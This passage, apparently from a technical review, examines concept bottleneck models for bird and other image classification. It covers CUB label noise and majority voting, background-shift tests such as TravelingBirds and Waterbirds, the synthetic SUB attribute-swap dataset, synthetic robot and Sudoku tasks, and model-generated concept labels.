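The voted labels contradict the workers' answers on about 18% of CUB's image-concept pairs. Certainty-scaled noise flips a similar share of labels. About 55% of the pairs are rated "definitely", so the average flip rate must be between 15% and 24%. But the two kinds of error are distributed differently across the dataset.

Real disagreement affects about 16% of the "definitely" answers and about 20% of the others, while the experiment flips 10% of the "definitely" answers and 20% to 40% of the others. When a bird's legs are hidden, the scheme can also label them both grey and black, although a worker who answers "not visible" marks neither color.

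Independent flips also spread errors evenly over the photographs. At a rate of 18%, nearly every photograph would have between 12 and 28 wrong labels. Saralajew and colleagues trace real disagreement to hidden parts, variation within a species and workers' mistakes. A photograph that shows only the head has far more disagreement than a clear side view.

Workers' errors also differ from random flips in their balance of false and missing labels. Randomly flipping 18% of an average photograph's labels would add about 16 concepts and remove about 4. The workers' answers add about 13 concepts to the species' list and remove about 7, roughly a third of those on it, so they erase more of the features that distinguish the species.

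### How much of the gain from voting is noise removal

According to *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024), the vote is meant to make the workers' answers more accurate and more coherent. The flipping experiments allow a rough test of how much accuracy and coherence each matter, since a vote would remove almost all the flips.

When Saralajew and colleagues replaced voted labels with the workers' answers, the concept bottleneck model lost 14.4 points and the concept embedding model lost 9.4. In the experiments of Penaloza and colleagues, the bottleneck model lost only 2.0 to 3.4 points under certainty-scaled and 20% group noise, which would leave at least three quarters of its 14.4-point loss to other causes. The embedding model lost 9.6 to 12.6 points under the same noise, enough to explain all of its 9.4-point loss.

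These comparisons are loose because the two groups used different image networks, and repeated runs of the cross-entropy models varied by 3 to 5 points under certainty-scaled noise. Park and colleagues' joint model also lost more than Penaloza's bottleneck. It scored 69.2% at 20% noise, about 11 points below the 80.1% that Koh and colleagues reported for joint training without flips. Random noise could therefore account for between a seventh and three quarters of the bottleneck model's loss.

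Another experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that wrong concept labels do much less harm when they are the same for every photograph of a species than when they vary at random. They asked ChatGPT to fill in the CUB concepts for each species and trained a model on the result. The new labels matched the standard ones only 21.8% of the time. This measure probably counts only concepts marked as present, since even two randomly chosen species agree on well over half of all their labels. Task accuracy was 68.5%, only 5.8 points below the 74.3% reached with the standard labels. Flipping just 10% of the labels at random lowered the same kind of model's accuracy by 16.6 points.

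This supports the view that voting helps largely by giving each species a fixed code, which a model can learn even if it describes the bird badly. The workers' answers provide no such code and identify the species for at most 37.5% of photographs.

A direct test would train the same model on four sets of labels: the voted lists, the voted lists with 18% random flips, the workers' answers, and a random list for each species. The difference in results between the first two would measure the effect of the random noise that voting removes. The difference between the second and third would measure the effect of errors and real differences that cluster in particular photographs. If the random lists gave nearly the same species accuracy as the voted lists, the meaning of the concepts would contribute very little to that accuracy.

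## Test sets with changed backgrounds and changed attributes

In CUB's original test photographs, species, plumage and background occur together much as they do in training, so a model could score well by looking at the wing, recognising the species or relying on the lake behind the bird. Two altered versions of CUB separate these possibilities. TravelingBirds puts each species in front of scenes it did not have in training, and SUB gives a bird one attribute that its species normally lacks, such as a red breast on a downy woodpecker.

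### How TravelingBirds moves the birds

Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds from the CUB photographs in four steps.

1. Cut each bird out of its photograph, using the outlines that come with the original dataset.
2. Give each of the 200 species its own randomly chosen type of scene from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by kind of location.
3. Paste every training bird onto a photograph of its species' scene type.
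4. Shuffle the pairing of species and scene types, and paste the test birds onto the new scenes.

In one example, every black-billed cuckoo in the training set is on a forest path, and every one in the test set is in a coffee shop. Because the test set reuses the training scenes, the coffee shop was probably another species' background during training. A model that links scenes with species is therefore steered towards a wrong answer, whereas a plain grey background would only remove the clue.

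TravelingBirds resembles Waterbirds, an earlier dataset that also pastes CUB birds onto new backgrounds. Waterbirds has only two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and two kinds of background, water and land. Researchers usually report accuracy by group, such as landbirds on water, and focus on the group with the lowest accuracy. Koh and colleagues call TravelingBirds more adversarial because it keeps all 200 species, uses many more scenes and changes the background paired with each species at test time.

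*AIM* (2025) trains image networks to mask out irrelevant regions. It tests them on TravelingBirds and uses the bird outlines to score how much of a network's evidence lies on the bird.

### Errors after the move

The table sets the errors of Koh and colleagues on TravelingBirds beside their errors on ordinary CUB.

| Model | Species error, CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
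|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | no concept outputs | no concept outputs |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The bottleneck models do worse than the standard network on ordinary photographs but 13 to 14 points better on birds moved to new backgrounds. Koh and colleagues attribute this to species sharing concepts. In training, the forest path appears with one species, so a network that predicts species directly can easily learn the link. A concept such as "black nape" belongs to about a quarter of the species and so appears against roughly 50 types of scene, which makes it easier to learn what a black nape looks like than to memorise the scenes.

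Class-level labels weaken this protection. In the training set, the scene type determines the species, and the species determines all 112 concept labels. A network with enough capacity could therefore still learn to predict "black nape" by recognizing the scenes paired with black-naped species. The bottleneck models may have done some of this, since their species error is still 24 to 28 points higher than on ordinary CUB.

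Koh and colleagues call the comparison a "toy experiment". They expect bottleneck models to be more robust only when the accidental feature, here the background, is more closely related to the final label than to the concepts, and they do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to improve robustness.

The two halves of the table also come from different models, because the TravelingBirds models were trained on images of birds pasted onto other backgrounds. Koh and colleagues do not report those models' error on new photographs with the training backgrounds, which would show how much the backgrounds improved accuracy before they were shuffled.

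*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports 51.8% accuracy for a bottleneck model with a linear label predictor, the same as the joint and independent models from 2020. Replacing the label predictor with small decision trees trained to imitate it lowers accuracy to 47.9%.

### Eight wrong labels out of 112

A concept error of 6.9 to 7.2% means that the models get about 8 of the 112 concept labels wrong on an average photograph, compared with just under 4 on ordinary CUB. They name the wrong species for nearly half of the photographs, even though their concept accuracy is about 93%, a figure that a paper could report as a sign that they understand birds.

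The label predictor has to separate 200 species, so even four extra mistakes among 112 labels can change its answer if they fall on labels that distinguish one species from another.

Concept error also rises with species error, and is between 14% and 16% of it for each of the three bottleneck models on both datasets. This would be expected if the background led the network to a wrong species and the network then predicted that species' list of concepts. The averages would look the same if the network first got individual concepts wrong and the label predictor then chose the wrong species. Counting wrong concepts separately for correctly and incorrectly identified birds would help distinguish these explanations.

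### What a pasted bird can and cannot test

TravelingBirds tests a worst case, measuring how much a model depends on the background when the background is misleading. In nature, backgrounds carry real information, since ducks are mostly on water wherever they are photographed. A model that treats water as modest evidence for a duck will usually benefit from doing so in a new location, but TravelingBirds penalises this. The score therefore probably overstates how much accuracy a model would lose in an ordinary change of location.

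The training birds are also pasted, so the training images have the same cut edges and odd lighting as the test images. This has the advantage of making the shuffled pairing the main difference between training and test, although a model trained only on cut-out birds may behave differently from one trained on natural photographs.

The test also can't show whether each concept score depends on the right part of the bird. A model that predicted belly concepts from the head, as the local model from Saralajew's group often did, could still score highly on TravelingBirds.

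### Coloured backgrounds

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, replaced the background scenes with plain colours. Each species has its own random colour, which appears behind it with 80% probability in training and in one test set, and with 30% probability in another test set. During training, their coop-CBM adds a second species prediction, made directly from the image features that also produce the concepts. An additional loss, COL, pulls together the features of images that share a concept label and separates the others.

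| Model | Species accuracy, colours as in training | Species accuracy, colours mostly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 86.9% | 27.7% |
| Independent bottleneck | 81.1% | 30.9% |
| Joint bottleneck | 83.6% | 32.9% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.0% | 34.0% |
| Coop-CBM with COL | 85.8% | 36.2% |

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou conclude that concept models rely on more stable features, and every concept model beats the standard network once the colours change. But the bottleneck reduced the dependence on colour only slightly. A program that used only the colour would score about 80% on one test set and about 30% on the one with changed colours, and all the models score within about six points of that 30%. Repeated runs varied by two to three points, more than coop-CBM's lead over the concept embedding model.

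The standard network's accuracy of 86.9% is higher than the 82.3% the same paper reports for it on ordinary CUB. Pairing backgrounds with species thus makes the task easier as long as the pairing holds. TravelingBirds results would probably show the same effect if papers reported the accuracy before the shuffle.

On CelebA, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou trained models to tell men from women using data in which blond hair was linked to women, then tested them on data with more blond men. The standard network reached 76.3% accuracy, and the independent and sequential bottlenecks did no better, at 76.2% and 76.1%. The joint bottleneck reached 80.1%, and coop-CBM with COL reached 82.0%.

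The concept models' advantage almost disappears when the change affects the whole picture. Across seven kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, the standard network averaged 63.3% accuracy on CUB, and the concept models averaged between 61.8% and 64.9%. Sharing concepts between species protects a model from relying on a clue that goes with one species, but it doesn't help when fog hides details of the bird.

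### Moving the birds only at test time

In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained their models on ordinary CUB photographs and used changed backgrounds only for testing. Judging by the names of the three test sets, one has random scenes, one has a fixed scene for each species, and one has black backgrounds.

All six concept models in the comparison scored between 56% and 65% on these sets, down from 73% to 80% on CUB. The concept embedding model, for example, fell from 79.0% to 60.2% with random scenes, 60.0% with fixed scenes and 62.1% with black backgrounds. Every model's scores with random and fixed scenes differ by less than 0.4 points. This makes sense because none of the models had learned to associate a species with a type of Places scene, so a consistent wrong scene lowers their accuracy no more than a random one.

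The black backgrounds are almost as harmful as the scenes, although they contain no cues to another species. Most of the loss must therefore come from losing the natural surroundings or from the unfamiliar look of a cut-out bird. The 60% in this experiment and the 52% of Koh and colleagues measure different things, although both are reported under the name TravelingBirds, so the higher number does not mean that concept models have become more robust since 2020. Cai and colleagues do not include a standard network, so their results can't show whether a bottleneck helps.

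Their own model, a modified concept embedding model, scored 64 to 65% on the three sets. It has a separate branch meant to capture information unrelated to the concepts, and during training it moves each image's vector for a present concept towards the average vector for that concept. It beats the ordinary concept embedding model by 3 to 4 points on changed backgrounds but by only 0.8 points on CUB, so most of the gain is specific to changed backgrounds.

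### When the concept list includes the background

The concepts in TravelingBirds all describe birds. Many newer models get their concepts automatically, from a language model or a general-purpose list, and these concepts can include backgrounds such as "grass" or "beach". The bottleneck then passes the background to the label predictor as an explicit concept.

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, tested three concept bottleneck models on Waterbirds, each built on image features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. Averaged over the two classes, the bottleneck models scored 97.8 to 98.8% on backgrounds like those in training but only 32.0 to 46.2% after the backgrounds changed. Guessing would give 50%, so the changed backgrounds were pushing these models towards the wrong class. A linear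 classifier on the same features fell to 54.1%, and CLIP with no training on the task scored 61.1%.

These results contradict the idea that a bottleneck is inherently robust, but the pattern is not universal. On MetaShift, another dataset with changed surroundings, the same three kinds of bottleneck scored 83.7 to 90.5%, above the linear classifier's 80.4% but below untrained CLIP's 94.7%.

Choi and colleagues propose adapting the concepts and the label predictor to the unlabelled test images. The provisional labels for this come from whichever of the two classifiers without a bottleneck is more confident. This raised the Waterbirds scores to between 60.7% and 62.7%. The method mostly recovers what CLIP could already do, and it needs a batch of images from the new setting.

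A simpler remedy is to remove the background concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) retrained two kinds of bottleneck on Waterbirds using only the concepts that describe birds. Worst-group scores rose by 0.06 to 0.13 on a 0-to-1 scale, and overall accuracy by 0.02 to 0.04.

Deleting the background concepts without retraining failed. For the paper's own model, accuracy rose by 0.40 on landbirds in front of water but fell by 0.53 on waterbirds in front of water, because the label predictor had relied on water to recognise waterbirds and had little other evidence to use.

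In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra have a person or a language model mark the concepts that should not matter, then remove those concepts and retrain the model. They report better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, MetaShift, CelebA and a set of skin images. This works only if the shortcut is in the concept list. TravelingBirds has no "coffee shop" concept, so whatever the models learn about scenes is hidden in the scores for concepts like "black nape".

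### SUB: one attribute replaced

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) change the bird instead of the background in *SUB*, a dataset of 38,400 synthetic images in which a CUB species has one attribute replaced. It covers 768 combinations of species and new attribute, with 50 images of each.

The number of concepts differs between versions of the *SUB* paper. The abstract of the latest, published version gives 33 species and 45 concepts, while the abstract on the conference website, written before the data came out, gives 32 concepts. The published supplement also lists 32 replacements, which suggests that the dataset has 32 concepts. Only 17 of them, such as a black crown or white wings, are among the 112 standard concepts, so the tests of bottleneck models use those.

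The images come from FLUX, a program that generates a picture from a text description by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. When the description gives a familiar bird an unusual feature, FLUX often fails to include that feature. Bader and colleagues therefore developed Tied Diffusion Guidance, which generates two pictures in parallel. To produce a European goldfinch with a black crown, it uses that description for one picture and replaces the species name with "a bird" for the other, which is easier to generate.

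At each step the program makes a prediction for each picture, $u$ for the goldfinch and $w$ for the generic bird. The method finds the share $\tau$ of entries on which the two predictions are most alike and averages them:

$$u'_k = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(u_k + w_k) & \text{if entry } k \text{ is in the most similar share } \tau, \\ u_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second prediction changes in the same way. At first $\tau$ is 100%, so the two pictures develop together and the goldfinch can take on the generic bird's black crown. Then $\tau$ shrinks exponentially and is zero in the last steps, so the program can add the details that make the bird a goldfinch. The dataset keeps only the goldfinch picture. For patterns and shapes, the second description names a real species that has the feature, such as the brown thrasher for a spotted breast.

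A model that answers questions about images then removed pictures that lacked the new attribute, had the wrong part changed or showed no real change. Four volunteers checked samples, and Bader and colleagues dropped combinations for which the automatic filter was unreliable. According to the volunteers' ratings, 98.9% of the new attributes' labels were correct on the 17 shared concepts. The corresponding figure for CUB is 57.5%, apparently the share of photographs in which the original worker also marked an attribute listed as present for the species.

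### Scores on the new and the replaced attribute

Each SUB image tests whether the model detects the new attribute and whether it stops reporting the one it replaced. Four simple strategies show how to interpret the results.

| Strategy | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the replaced one |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the picture perfectly | 100% | 0% |
| Copies the species' usual list | 0% | 100% |
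| Always answers "absent" | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

Bader and colleagues set chance at 50% because a bottleneck model gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each concept. But a model trained mostly on "absent" labels tends to answer "absent", so it can score far below 50% on new attributes and still get some information from the picture. The table below gives the results, with the paper's scores for removed attributes converted to the share of cases in which a model still reports the attribute.

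| Model or person | Labels in training | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the replaced one | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | Class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | Class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Concept embedding model | Class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Bottleneck trained separately for each concept | Class-level | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
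| Independent bottleneck | Per-image | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | Per-image | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| Human annotators | None | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

The independent and joint bottlenecks with class-level labels score highest on CUB, but on SUB they predict the missing attribute more often than the visible one. This suggests that they infer attributes from the species, although they also detect a fair number of the new attributes. The model with separately trained concepts predicts "absent" almost every time on SUB. Its 79.4% on CUB is close to the roughly 80% that always predicting "absent" should score.

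The concept embedding model has the best score on new attributes, 45.7%, which Bader and colleagues stress is below chance. But it predicts the new attribute more than three times as often as the replaced one, so it clearly responds to the change. Its CUB accuracy of 81.3% is unusually low for this kind of model. Cai and colleagues report 96.2% and Saralajew's group found 94.9%, so the version in this test may not be typical.

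### Why people score 82% on CUB

The human score of 82.5% on CUB is the share of the crowdworkers' original answers that match the majority label of the species, not the result of people looking at the photographs again. The same comparison gave Saralajew's group 82%. The 14-point lead of the best bottleneck models over "humans" therefore reflects the labels the models trained on.

Volunteers looked at three SUB images of each combination. For each image, they saw all the options for one property, such as every crown colour, and picked the one shown. They chose the intended attribute 94.0% of the time. Their task was somewhat easier than the models', because they knew that one of a few options was likely to be right, whereas a bottleneck model can answer "absent" to all of them.

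Bader and colleagues tested general models that match images with text, including CLIP, on a task closer to the volunteers'. These models pick one option from the group or "none", so chance depends on the number of options. It averages 9.3%, and is about 6% for a colour question with 15 options plus "none" and 20% for a pattern question with four plus "none". The best model chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time, far above chance but about half the human rate of 92.4%. The models also chose the replaced attribute in 18 to 27% of cases, two to three times the chance rate.

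### Class-level labels as a cause

The earlier abstract attributes the failure to training with class-level labels. The published abstract omits that sentence and says only that the models struggle to identify concepts when the images change. The results support the weaker claim better. With per-image labels, the independent bottleneck predicts the replaced attribute in 26.4% of cases, compared with 48.4% with class-level labels, so it depends less on the species. But it also predicts the new attribute less often, in 32.8% of cases compared with 40.8%.

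Per-image labels thus made the model less likely to repeat a species' usual attributes, but not much better at recognising the attributes shown in the image. Saralajew's group found a similarly partial improvement in its body-part tests. CUB's per-image labels are noisy, but even perfect labels would give a model few examples of the unusual combinations in SUB, because a species' crown colour is the same in most of its photographs.

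### Whether synthetic images lower the scores

Models trained on photographs may do worse on generated pictures for reasons unrelated to concepts. CUB models are sensitive to how an image looks. In the corruption and black-background experiments, their species accuracy fell by nearly 20 points even though the birds' attributes stayed the same.

Bader and colleagues' checks show that people can see the new attributes, which rules out bad pictures as the main explanation. The human score is somewhat inflated, because volunteers had also helped decide which combinations to keep. The general image-text models have seen a far wider range of pictures than CUB contains, but they also find fewer than half of the new attributes.

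The comparison between new and replaced attributes is stronger evidence because it uses the same synthetic images for both. An unfamiliar style could make a model fail to detect a white wing, but it doesn't readily explain why the model predicts the black wing that the image no longer shows. Models could still favor the replaced attributes partly because they tend to predict those attributes for any bird.

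The volunteers also checked whether the birds still looked like their species. They recognised more than half of the images for 27 of the 33 species, and more than 90% for ten species. Bader and colleagues consider this good enough because the aim is to show a visible attribute on varied birds. Recognisability matters more for the claim that models copy attributes from the species, since a model can't copy a grebe's attribute list from a picture that no longer looks like a grebe.

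A direct control for style would use the same generator to draw the same species with their normal attributes. If a model's concept accuracy stayed near 97% on those images, the style would have little effect and the failures on SUB would come from the replaced attribute. The published results compare SUB only with real CUB photographs, so the size of the style effect is unknown.

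## New labels, synthetic datasets and fuller reporting

An image generator produced SUB's pictures from requests for specific attributes, so the intended attribute of each picture is known, but the birds still belong to species with their usual plumage. Skirzyński and colleagues instead use a program that draws fictional robots, records each robot's body parts as concepts, and computes the final label with a formula that the experimenter chooses.

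### Robots with a known rule

The model classifies each robot as a Glorp or a Drent. A robot has nine body parts with two basic forms each, such as a round or square head. Feet come in ten finer shapes and hands in six, which makes 7,680 different robots.

In the main experiments the program gives each robot a score,

$$s = 6\,(\text{closed mouth} + \text{round body} + \text{round head} + \text{antennae} + \text{triangular ears}) + 8\,(\text{pointy feet}) - 3\,(\text{knees}) - 2\,(\text{elbows}) - 16.5,$$

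where each part counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if not. It then labels the robot a Glorp with probability $\sigma(4.2\,s)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A robot with a closed mouth, a round head, pointy feet and knees, and none of the other listed parts, scores 0.5 and is a Glorp with 89% probability. If it also has elbows, it scores −1.5 and is almost certainly a Drent. The concept lists leave out elbows, so a model that got every concept right could still misclassify this robot.

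Experimenters can change the formula, how often each kind of robot appears, and the picture resolution, or replace the pictures with written descriptions or tables. They can also delete concept labels, either at random or more often where the concept is present. Training then skips the deleted labels, whereas the processing of the knee data turned unscored features into zeros.

A Glorp can have flat feet and a Drent pointy ones. No single list of parts fits all Glorps, so a model can't get high concept accuracy by recognising the type and copying its list. The program could also help measure the artifact in CUB. If experimenters generated many robot species and applied the majority vote to their parts, they could compare the voted labels with the true ones and see how much the vote inflates each score.

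### Helping an expert decide

The first demonstration, decision support, simulates an expert who can see a robot's parts but doesn't know the formula. The training robots have only six of the ten foot shapes found in the test robots. One concept list uses the formula's categories, including "pointy feet". A second list simulates annotators who name only the shapes they have seen, so it replaces "pointy feet" with six separate foot shapes. The other three lists come from automatic tools.

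The table gives the accuracy of a plain concept bottleneck model before and after perfect corrections, averaged over ten runs. An ordinary network without concepts reaches 88%.

| Concept list | Before correction | With all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The formula's categories (7 concepts) | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Foot shapes seen in training (12) | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same 12 concepts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
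| Concepts chosen by a language model (12) | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP (12) | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With the second list, the bottleneck model scores about two points below the ordinary network even after perfect corrections. In the test set, 40% of the robots have a foot shape that isn't on the list. All six foot concepts are correctly marked "absent" for these robots, so the label predictor can't determine whether their feet are pointy. It classifies 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the other robots.

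The concept embedding model did not solve this, although its vectors contained the missing information. When Skirzyński and colleagues trained a classifier on the vectors of robots with new foot shapes, it told pointy from flat feet with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on the familiar shapes got between 30% and 90% of the new ones right, depending on the run. The model's own label predictor had also been trained only on familiar shapes.

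On the three automatic lists, corrections make the plain model worse. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' concept scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. This changed no yes-or-no prediction, but accuracy fell by roughly as much as with the true labels. The label predictor must therefore have relied on information in the unrounded scores, which any correction erases.

They also compared two imperfect correctors, a simulated expert and a language model, that each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's produced 11%. The expert was equally accurate on every concept, but the language model did no better than guessing on knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. Average accuracy can therefore hide the errors that most affect the final label.

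### Saving work on Sudoku boards

The second demonstration, automation, has a model check completed Sudoku boards. Its 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The model answers only when it is confident enough to meet a target of 99% accuracy on the boards it answers. It passes the others to a person, who can check a few concepts instead of the whole board. Coverage is the share of boards that the model ends up answering, and

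$$\text{work saved} = \text{coverage} - \text{average share of the 27 concepts that a person checks}.$$

| Picture quality | Ordinary network, coverage | Bottleneck, no checks | Up to 3 concepts checked: coverage / work saved | All concepts checked: coverage / work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels per cell | 2.6% | 79.8% | 84.0% / 81.9% | 88.5% / 74.5% |
| 10 pixels per cell | 4.3% | 58.8% | 70.6% / 66.6% | 88.5% / 66.6% |

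On the sharper pictures, checking every concept saves less work on average than checking three, because the extra checks take more work than their answers save. However, the averages vary by 6 to 12 points between sets of runs, so the order could change.

Blurring the pictures lowers concept accuracy only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but it raises the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. If errors were independent, the shares would be about 50% and 89%. The actual shares are lower because errors cluster, probably since one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once.

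The bottleneck's large lead over the ordinary network depends on the task. The models trained on only 600 boards, and the ordinary network got one label per board, while the bottleneck got 27 more that spell out the steps of the rule. As in the CelebA task with 256 classes, the concepts are the parts that make up the label. Skirzyński and colleagues expect similar results for forms that must meet many conditions at once, but nobody has such a rule for telling sparrows apart.

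### Labels from people who looked at each image

The same researchers tested corrections on two real datasets with per-image labels. In Derm7pt, which has 2,022 skin images, clinicians recorded seven features used to recognise melanoma. Correcting the bottleneck model's predictions for up to five of these features raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A model that learned its concepts from CLIP started at 69.7% and dropped to about 60% after two to five corrections. The Derm7pt results, like those for the knee x-rays, suggest that accurate per-image corrections can help when the concepts are the features doctors use for the diagnosis.

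The CUB experiment used the first 25 species, about 1,400 photographs, with the workers' original answers for all 312 attributes. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%, but up to ten corrections raised it only to 42.5%. The 70.6% is far above 37.5%, the concept-only reference accuracy calculated from the workers' answers on the full dataset, presumably because there are an eighth as many species to confuse and nearly three times as many concepts. A concept-only reference accuracy therefore applies only to the species and concepts used to calculate it. The CUB result comes from a single run.

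In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) used two other datasets with per-image labels. RIVAL10 has images of everyday objects and animals labeled with 18 attributes, and WBCAtt has images of white blood cells labeled with attributes that pathologists use. The researchers first measured how well CLIP detects the concepts without further training, then trained it with concept labels for a few images per class.

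| Dataset | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (312 concepts) | 24.4% | 63.5% | 39.1 points |
| AwA2 (85) | 49.0% | 81.1% | 32.1 points |
| RIVAL10 (18) | 58.9% | 77.5% | 18.6 points |
| WBCAtt | 42.6% | 64.2% | 21.6 points |

Like the 21.8% match of ChatGPT's bird labels, the 24.4% on CUB probably counts mainly the concepts that are present.

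The training method also assumes, as class-level labels do, that images of the same class share the same concepts. Part of its loss pulls their concept scores together, so that a few labelled images can inform the rest. This suits AwA2, where all photographs of an animal share their labels, better than it suits blood cells, where two neutrophils (a common type of white blood cell) can have differently shaped nuclei. The gain is larger on AwA2 than on the two datasets with per-image labels, which fits this explanation, although CLIP's starting performance also differed between datasets.

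Judging the 64% on blood cells requires knowing how often two pathologists give the same answer. The model would be close to the practical limit if they agreed on 70% of the attributes, but still far from it if they agreed on 95%.

### Labels written by models

Labeling the concepts in each image takes little human work when a model does it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares the labels from three such models with the datasets' own. The models are CLIP; Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a phrase; and LLaVA, which answers questions about an image. A model's precision falls when it adds concepts that the dataset doesn't list, and its recall falls when it misses listed ones. The labels in Shapes3D are exact because its images are computer-generated.

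| Labelling model | Shapes3D, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO scores very well on CUB, where its output is compared with the 112 class-level labels. But a careful description of each photograph shouldn't match those labels so closely, because they contradict the original annotators' labels on 18% of pairs. A likely explanation is that the labelling model is given the species. The paper's prompt for LLaVA includes the image's class name, following earlier work that used Grounding DINO. A model prompted with "crow" can report black wings without detecting them in the image. On CelebA, where each portrait has its own labels, both models have much lower precision,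 although LLaVA's recall is about the same.

Model-written labels remove some of the workers' errors. A single model is more likely than thousands of workers to use "buff" and "brown" consistently, and it can label every image. But models add their own errors. Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to all its parts, so a mostly black bird with a white belly may be labelled as having a black belly. This mistake recurs across similar photographs, so averaging over them won't remove it.

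When a language model also chooses the concepts, some can't be seen in the images. Lists written for CUB include "a loud, harsh cry", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse".

The same paper introduces a measure of leakage that class-level labels can distort. It sorts the concepts from least to most related to the final label. For each $\ell$, it trains one classifier on the model's predictions for the first $\ell$ concepts and another on their true labels, and compares their F1 scores:

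$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1(\text{predicted concepts}) - F_1(\text{true concepts}).$$

The measure averages the positive gaps and rescales them to a maximum of 1. The five models score between 0.41 and 0.99 on CelebA, but at most 0.10 on CUB. However, CUB's class-level labels identify the species, so the classifier with the true labels becomes very hard to beat as $\ell$ grows. If the workers' answers were the reference instead, the gaps on CUB would probably be much larger. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the CUB models don't leak.

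### Attributes from GPT-5

*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* uses OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to build PartAttrCUB, a dataset that links attributes to locations in each image. It covers the first 70 CUB species, for which people had already outlined the birds' parts by hand. The researchers merged the outlines into eight parts and followed these steps.

1. Ask GPT-5 for visual attributes of each part.
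2. Remove near-duplicates, and keep the attributes whose match with an image best predicts whether they fit its caption.
3. Group species whose part looks alike, and give each group a shared set of attributes.
4. Check by hand that the attributes fit the right part, and review a random sample of the images.

Each photograph has its own outlines, so the dataset can test whether a model uses the head region when it predicts a head concept. The attributes, however, are assigned to groups of species. One group contains the ivory gull and the California gull, and its attributes include "seasonal fine brown penciling" on the head. Every photograph of these gulls gets that attribute, even if it was taken in the season when the marks are missing. GPT-5 replaces the crowdworkers' vocabulary and adds finer detail, but the main artifact of the majority vote remains, because a photograph can still be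 labeled with an attribute it doesn't show.

A model trained on some of the 70 species also has to find the parts and attributes on the others. In the highest-scoring setting, the regions marked by the paper's CLIP-based model overlapped the correct ones by 48.7% on species seen in training and 26.0% on new ones. Like AwA2's split by animal, this split shows how much of the performance depends on having seen the species.

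### Whether the concept list matters at all

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that some models reach high accuracy with meaningless concepts. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs, such models scored above 85% with either random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts.

The reason is algebraic. Many recent models compute the concept scores by multiplying image features $f(x)$ by a matrix $W_c$, and the label by multiplying those scores by another matrix $W_f$. The two steps reduce to one:

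$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x).$$

The model then behaves like an ordinary linear classifier for any list of concepts, though a short list limits what $W$ can express. With 112 concepts and 200 species, $W$ has a rank of at most 112. Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear layer before the concept scores so that the choice of concepts affects accuracy. The 2020 bird model already has a deep non-linear network at that point, so the reduction to a linear classifier doesn't apply to it. But it can still learn arbitrary species codes from class-level labels, as the experiment with ChatGPT's bird concepts suggested.

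They also propose a way to check a concept list before training. A model such as CLIP scores the match between an image and each of the $K$ concepts. After standardising the scores $c_1, \dots, c_K$, they turn them into shares that add up to 1 and calculate the entropy:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{c_k}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k.$$

If four concepts score 3, 0, 0 and 0, the entropy is about 0.53. If all four score the same, it is 1.39, the maximum. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out, which Tapli and colleagues take as a sign of a suitable list. They calculate entropy for each image, and also for each class after averaging the scores of its images.

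The measure is quick, but it gives distinctive concepts high scores whether or not they are correct. A list of the species' own names would probably score very well. The version for classes also hides differences between birds of one species, much as the majority vote does. Because the maximum grows with $K$, lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable. Tapli and colleagues also recommend testing concepts more directly by training the model with relevant and irrelevant concepts and comparing the accuracies.

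### A fuller results table

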